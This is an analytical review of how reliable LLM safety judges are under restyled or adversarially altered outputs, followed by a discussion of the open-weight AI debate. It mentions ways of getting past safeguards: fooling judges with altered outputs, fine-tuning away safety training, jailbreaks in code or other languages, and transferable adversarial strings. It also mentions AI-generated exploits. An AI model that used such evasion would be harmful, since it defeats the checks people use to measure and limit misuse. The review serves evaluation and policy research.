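The test used 100 model outputs from an existing dataset, 50 harmful and 50 harmless according to the majority of three human annotators. A language model was told to rewrite each output as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story, keeping its meaning and information. The new versions were then labelled by humans without reference to the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched on at least 99% of the examples in every style. A reliable judge should therefore have given almost the same answers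 for the new versions as for the originals.

The HarmBench judge labelled 6 of the 50 harmful outputs safe in their original form and 18 of them safe as stories, so its false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed (of 50), original | As stories | Harmless outputs flagged (of 50), original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
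| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose these 100 outputs were one model's answers to 100 harmful requests. The true attack success rate would be 50% in both styles, but the rate measured by the HarmBench judge would be 55% for the originals (44 harmful outputs caught plus 11 false alarms) and 39% for the stories (32 plus 7). The model would appear safer just because its style had changed.

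The effect of style was sometimes small or beneficial. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, and LLaMA Guard 3 became a little stricter with stories. In a separate test, outputs were deliberately altered to mislead the judges. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four on the original outputs, but it labelled all 50 harmful outputs safe after they were altered.

The HarmBench judge's false negative rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 harmful outputs. Standard 95% intervals run from about 6% to 24% for the originals and from about 24% to 50% for the stories. The increase is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the judge saw the same 50 outputs each time. Even if it had caught all six of its original misses in story form and missed 18 other outputs, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. It is less clear how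 far the result extends to other judges, since one model did all the rewriting and all four judges date from 2024 or earlier.

### What this means for the fine-tuning study

The earlier fine-tuning study measured harm with the HarmBench judge. If h is the true share of harmful answers, the measured attack success rate is

h × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − h) × false positive rate

where the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. On the original outputs in *Know Thy Judge* it was 0.22. If that rate had applied to the fine-tuned models, even a perfectly safe model would have scored about 22%, and a result of 0% would have been practically impossible. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms there, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. Its error rates evidently depend on the kind of answer it sees, so nobody can simply apply them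 to the older figures as a correction.

The 0% results are fairly resistant to this problem. False alarms could only have raised them, so they would be wrong only if the judge missed harmful answers. If it missed each harmful answer independently with probability 0.36, it would miss five in a row only 0.6% of the time. But the misses might not be independent, because fine-tuned models tend to answer in the same format, and a format that causes one miss could cause a miss every time.

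The 23.85% figure is much less certain. If the HarmBench judge made errors at the same rates as on the original outputs, the formula gives a true rate of about 3%. If it missed harmful answers as often as it did on the stories and raised no false alarms, the formula gives about 37%. Paraphrase's advantage over ordinary safety data is more certain than the size of that advantage, because the same judge scored both, but this assumes that the two sets of answers were similar in style.

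A model can also get a low harm score because it has lost the ability to give coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often replied to safety questions with a single letter or word. Their judge, LLaMA Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. After training on one multiple-choice set, the measured harm rate of the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and at least some of that increase probably came from the judge's mistakes. Another judge might label the same replies safe, giving the model a good score even though it hadn't refused anything. The datasets in *Do as I do (Safely)* also had short, fixed answers, so meaningless replies may partly explain its 0% figures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

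The results also depend on the choice of test requests. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of requests and more harmful on another, according to the same judge.

### Judges in 2026

Later studies support the general warning in *Know Thy Judge*, though the errors they found often went in the other direction. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that four models had produced under five kinds of attack. They compared four judges with the human labels on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and many results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. When harmful requests were put directly to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the model's outputs.

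The judges often overstated harm. An attack that tries thousands of variations on a request gives a judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough for the attack to count as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

The coin-flip comparison applies only to difficult cases. The human labellers saw only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. Accuracy over all outputs would presumably be much higher. This selection also means the study can't show how much harm the first judge missed.

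Changing a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts as much as changing the outputs it judges. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Xinran Zhang gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured harm rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across the six models tested came from copyright requests, where the rate shifted by 39.6 percentage points. No other category shifted by more than 5.4 points, so the result is less worrying for weapons or cybercrime than the overall range suggests. The models ranked safest and least safe kept their positions, but several in the middle changed order. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was most accurate.

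Companies also want judges to apply different rules, because content acceptable in journalism may be unacceptable in a school's chatbot. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including much newer models than the four in *Know Thy Judge*. Explanations of recent slang and events helped the judges interpret unfamiliar requests. When the instructions redefined what counted as unsafe, however, the judges mostly kept to the definition they had learned in training, so a company's scores could largely reflect that definition instead of its own safety policy.

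In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim cite the 0.24 rise in false negatives as a reason to train judges differently. They propose generating varied criteria for each training example, so that the judge learns to apply the criteria it is given instead of memorising one template.

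## The case for open-source generative AI

Developers can't impose defences such as Paraphrase on people who fine-tune downloaded weights. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues nonetheless argued in two 2024 papers, both with Eiras as first author, that developers should be free to publish weights. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* makes the case for models like those available in 2024. ICML chose this 24-author position paper for an oral presentation. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a longer version with 25 authors, extends the argument to far more capable systems.

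Both papers carry a notice that not every author agrees with every view in them, so they are weak evidence of what Eiras thinks. Both acknowledge Meta, which organised the workshop where the work began and provided travel grants. Meta had no editorial input, but it publishes the LLaMA models and so had an interest in the conclusion.

### Measuring openness

A model's weights are only the end product of a long process, though people often call a model open source when they can download them. In the position paper, Eiras and colleagues divide that process into training, evaluation and deployment. Training involves code and data for pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, evaluation includes the code and data for safety tests, and deployment needs the weights and the code that runs them. They grade each part separately and count the weights as data.

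| Grade | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: not released | D1: not released |
| 2 | C2: public, highly restrictive licence | D2: available only through a paid interface |
| 3 | C3: public, moderately restrictive licence | D3: public, highly or moderately restrictive licence |
| 4 | C4: public, slightly restrictive licence | D4: public, slightly restrictive licence |
| 5 | C5: public, no restrictions | D5: public, no restrictions |

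A licence scores one point for each of five permissions it grants. Five points means no restrictions, four means slightly restrictive, two or three means moderately restrictive, and zero or one means highly restrictive.

LLaMA-2's licence scores three out of five, with one point for each permission it grants. It allows research, commercial use for services with up to 700 million monthly users, and copyright over what people build from the model. It doesn't let people modify the model however they like or release the result under a different licence. LLaMA-2's weights therefore get D3 and the code that runs them gets C3. The licence for Cohere's Command R models also scores three, but it forbids commercial use and allows free modification. That difference would matter to a business, so the score is only a rough guide.

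Grading each part of a model separately is more informative than giving the whole model one label. In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues give Mistral 7B's weights the top grade and its training data the bottom one. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, gets top grades for its pre-training code, pre-training data and weights. People describe both models as open source, but outsiders can check what the model learned from only in Pythia's case. At the closed end of the scale, GPT-3.5's weights oddly get a D2 because customers can pay to query the model, although they can't download it.

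The position paper grades the openness of 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023, chosen mainly for their user ratings, citations and downloads. Weights and the code to run them were about as likely to be open as closed. Training data was mostly closed, and the code and data for safety evaluation were among the least open. An outsider could often download a model but not repeat its developer's safety tests. This is a serious gap because the choice of judge and test requests can change the result so much.

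The longer paper adds models from early 2024, for a total of 45, and reports that the most open ones, such as Pythia and T5, performed worst. Both were older and much smaller than the leading closed models, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of openness itself. Meta's LLaMA-3, released in April 2024, had a rating of 1,210 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and GPT-4 had 1,259. A gap of that size implies that people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 57% of the time.

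### Benefits and harms in the near and mid term

The argument divides the development of generative AI into three stages, defined by adoption and capability instead of dates. In the near term, people are still exploring existing technology. In the mid term, its use is widespread and developers scale it up, with predictable improvements. The long term starts with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable. These definitions avoid predicting dates, but someone has to notice when a stage has ended. The position paper covers only the first two stages, and Eiras and colleagues say they would need to redo their risk assessment if a disruptive change broke its assumptions.

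For these two stages, the longer paper lists 12 benefits of openness and two harms. Many of the benefits come from being able to inspect and change a model. Researchers can study its internal activity and repeat one another's experiments. A hospital or bank can run it on its own computers without sending private data to a supplier, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it themselves. Sharing weights can also save energy, because fewer groups have to train a model from scratch. The case on cost is weaker, because users still have to pay for staff and computers even though the weights may be free. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations benefit most.

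The first harm is that people can fine-tune an open model to produce unsafe content, as the makers of various "uncensored" models have done. The second is that a developer can't recall a release or force anyone to update it, whereas a company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it when a fault appears.

In reply to the second harm, Eiras and colleagues suggest that attackers will lose interest in old open models as better closed models appear with stronger safeguards and monitoring. This is not very convincing, because an attacker whom those safeguards would stop has a good reason to keep using the old model. The reply also fits badly with the paper's claims that closed models' safeguards are easy to bypass and that open models are catching up.

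A bigger problem with setting 12 benefits against two harms is that, unless stated otherwise, both papers use "open source" to mean that everything is public, including the training data, which the survey shows was rare. Some of the benefits depend on that data. Disclosing it could help settle copyright disputes, for example. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a similar point about science, since tracing how a bias gets from the data into the model requires the data. A typical open-weight release therefore has only some of the benefits but both of the harms, because a malicious user needs only the weights.

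### How much risk does openness add?

Much of the case depends on comparing open models with closed ones rather than with a world without AI. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the additional risk that open models create beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

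Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a particular misuse. An analyst should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then give evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete by this standard. Those studies hadn't shown that the risks were large, though they may have been.

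The marginal risk varies a lot between misuses. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and the models could run on a phone or laptop, so controlling their spread was not feasible.

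The longer paper is more reassuring about deepfakes. Eiras and colleagues rate existing safeguards as "excellent", but they are rating protection against attacks at scale, such as an attempt to sway an election. They accept that targeting one individual requires little skill. Intimate deepfakes can do serious harm even with a single victim, so the rating largely fails to cover them.

Eiras and colleagues also argue that closed models are less secure than people assume. Users have bypassed the models' safeguards by writing in code or in another language, and an early Mistral customer leaked one of the company's models. Other researchers have removed closed models' safety training through fine-tuning services that the models' providers sell. These are good reasons not to treat a closed model as safe, but they don't show that open and closed models are equally risky.

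Eiras's own research provides some of the evidence against equality between open and closed models. In the fine-tuning study, Eiras and colleagues write that it is "impossible to prevent malicious actors" from fine-tuning released weights on harmful data. A closed provider can at least filter the data and mix in safety examples.

On weapons, the longer paper by Eiras and colleagues argues instead that information is rarely the main obstacle to building a biological or nuclear weapon, because the attacker also needs controlled materials, equipment and practical skill. They conclude that AI did little to raise the existing biological risk. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, when, as Kapoor and colleagues note, two recent studies had found that language models gave people little more help than the internet. But the conclusion depends on what the models can do. According to Christ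 Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), an Oxford college's account of new research, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had warned in reports by August 2025 that leading models might soon be able to help create biological or chemical threats.

The argument about cyberattacks has held up less well. Eiras and colleagues expected little added risk because they saw no evidence that AI could discover new exploits. They also thought that attackers using variations on known exploits would have to scan widely for out-of-date systems, and that existing defences would detect the scanning. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. The flaws weren't entirely new, since the fixes were already public, but an attacker wouldn't need to search for out-of-date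 systems, because no ordinary user would have had the fix yet. The result also casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' low rating, which assumed that defenders would keep the advantage.

### Highly capable models and the long term

A year before the two papers, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They agreed that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm, and thought that the models of 2023 probably didn't yet pose the most extreme risks.

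Openness usually helps defenders of ordinary software. Attackers could find many of the flaws anyway, while a patch normally fixes a flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues expect openness to be less favourable to defenders of AI models. Researchers often don't understand the cause of a model's bad behaviour, their fixes are usually partial, and nobody can make users of downloaded copies install them. Access to one model's weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used two open models to find strings of text that made models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models such as GPT-4. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders will differ between models and uses.

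In the position paper, Eiras and colleagues cite this work as an example of calls for closed models. They reply that the risks are real but sometimes exaggerated, "possibly motivated by the economic interests of market leaders", and that most of them apply to closed models too. The point about motives may be fair for some companies, but it hardly applies to Seger and colleagues, who mostly worked at universities and research institutes. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because the position paper defends open-sourcing near- and mid-term models, while Seger and colleagues worry about later ones.

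In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues also discuss the long term, which they take to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They call the discussion highly speculative and say that AGI may never arrive, but they argue that in two situations openness would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe.

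In the first, AGI arrives before anyone knows how to make it do what its developers intend. Eiras and colleagues think that nobody could contain such a system, so it would hardly matter whether it was open or closed. Openness before that point could make this outcome less likely, because more scientists could work on alignment and would see early warnings when it failed. This is plausible, and much safety research does depend on open weights, including much of the work in the previous section. But open models also help people make AI more capable, and the paper gives no reason to expect that they help alignment research more.

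In the second situation, developers can make AGI do what they want, and the danger is that one company or government controls it and becomes too powerful for anyone else to oversee. If the system is open, regulators can use it to check companies, and consumers can use it to protect their own interests. This is the strongest part of the long-term case, because restricting access does not by itself stop the owner from abusing the system.

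The balance-of-power argument still depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a balance of power would keep people safe, which fails if a small group can do damage faster than everyone else can prevent it. The second is that having a model's weights gives people comparable power. Eiras and colleagues themselves expect AGI to favour organisations with the most capital, infrastructure and data, and a regulator with a copy of the weights might still have far less computing power than the company it oversees.

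Alignment in this argument also means obedience to the system's "creators and providers". If fine-tuning can still remove safety training, an open AGI would obey whoever modified it. This is supposed to create a balance of power, but it would also give a terrorist group a cooperative system. Seger and colleagues prefer to expand access in stages, starting with researchers and auditors, and to give the public more say in how companies develop AI. These measures would reduce the risk of misuse, but it is much less clear whether they would restrain a company that already had AGI.

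### Who should be responsible?

Eiras and colleagues want governments to regulate the improper use of generative AI without restricting the development of open models. If a fraudster adapted an open model to write scam messages, the fraudster would be liable, not the developer, unless the developer had built the model to encourage such misuse. Developers would also lose this protection if they obtained training data or produced models that they had reason to think were illegal at the time. The paper also calls for support for people harmed by AI in ways that nobody could prevent.

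The longer paper recommends that developers voluntarily consult affected communities before development begins, publish their training data, test for safety, and document what a model is for and how well it works. Eiras and colleagues fear that legal uncertainty would suppress a fragile open-source community, because small developers can't foresee every use of their models and can't afford lawyers as easily as a large company could. In the position paper, they add that openness should also be voluntary, because forcing companies to publish expensive models would discourage investment.

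Seger and colleagues doubt that voluntary standards are enough when the stakes are high, and suggest that governments use liability, licensing or fines. The survey partly supports their view, since developers were free to publish their safety evaluations and most did not. A developer who is never liable for misuse also has less reason to pay for tests and safeguards. A rule that applied only to the most capable models could spare small developers much of the burden, although someone would have to set the threshold.

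### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most encouraging technical result for open models came in August 2025, when researchers from Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a way to keep models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. According to Christ Church, they used keyword lists and a trained classifier to remove about 8–9% of the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on up to 25,000 papers on topics such as virology and bioweapons, which made the method over ten times more effective than earlier ones.

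This partly addresses the problem that Eiras and colleagues raised in the fine-tuning study. Nobody can prevent an attacker from fine-tuning the weights, but filtering can make doing so much less useful. The test used a little over 300 million tokens (pieces of text), while developers train large models on trillions. An attacker with enough money and time might therefore still succeed. Filtering is also likely to work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised enough to remove without damaging much else.

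Cyberattacks are a harder case, because the skills overlap with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Filtering removed a small part of the new ability, and the rest was released with the weights. Still, it shows that a developer can publish a leading model and withhold some of its abilities, an option that tends to be missed when the choice is framed as open or closed.

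The release also shows that being able to download a model doesn't put it within most people's reach. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, roughly 40 times the size of the largest LLaMA-2. Few individuals could run a model that large, so most would have to rent access from a hosting company. That company could in principle monitor them for misuse, but it would also gain some of the control that openness was supposed to spread.

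Eiras and colleagues predicted in the position paper that the gap between open and closed models would narrow, and they were broadly right. SemiAnalysis compared leading models on sets of four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result in each period was 100. LLaMA-2 averaged 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, but by December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026.

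The true gap may be somewhat larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests.

Even a ten-month lag behind closed models is short enough to make open models more useful for research and business, a benefit both papers describe. It also means that a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in an open one, which nobody can recall. Seger and colleagues thought that some models could become safe to release once society had better defences, but these estimates leave less than a year to build those defences.
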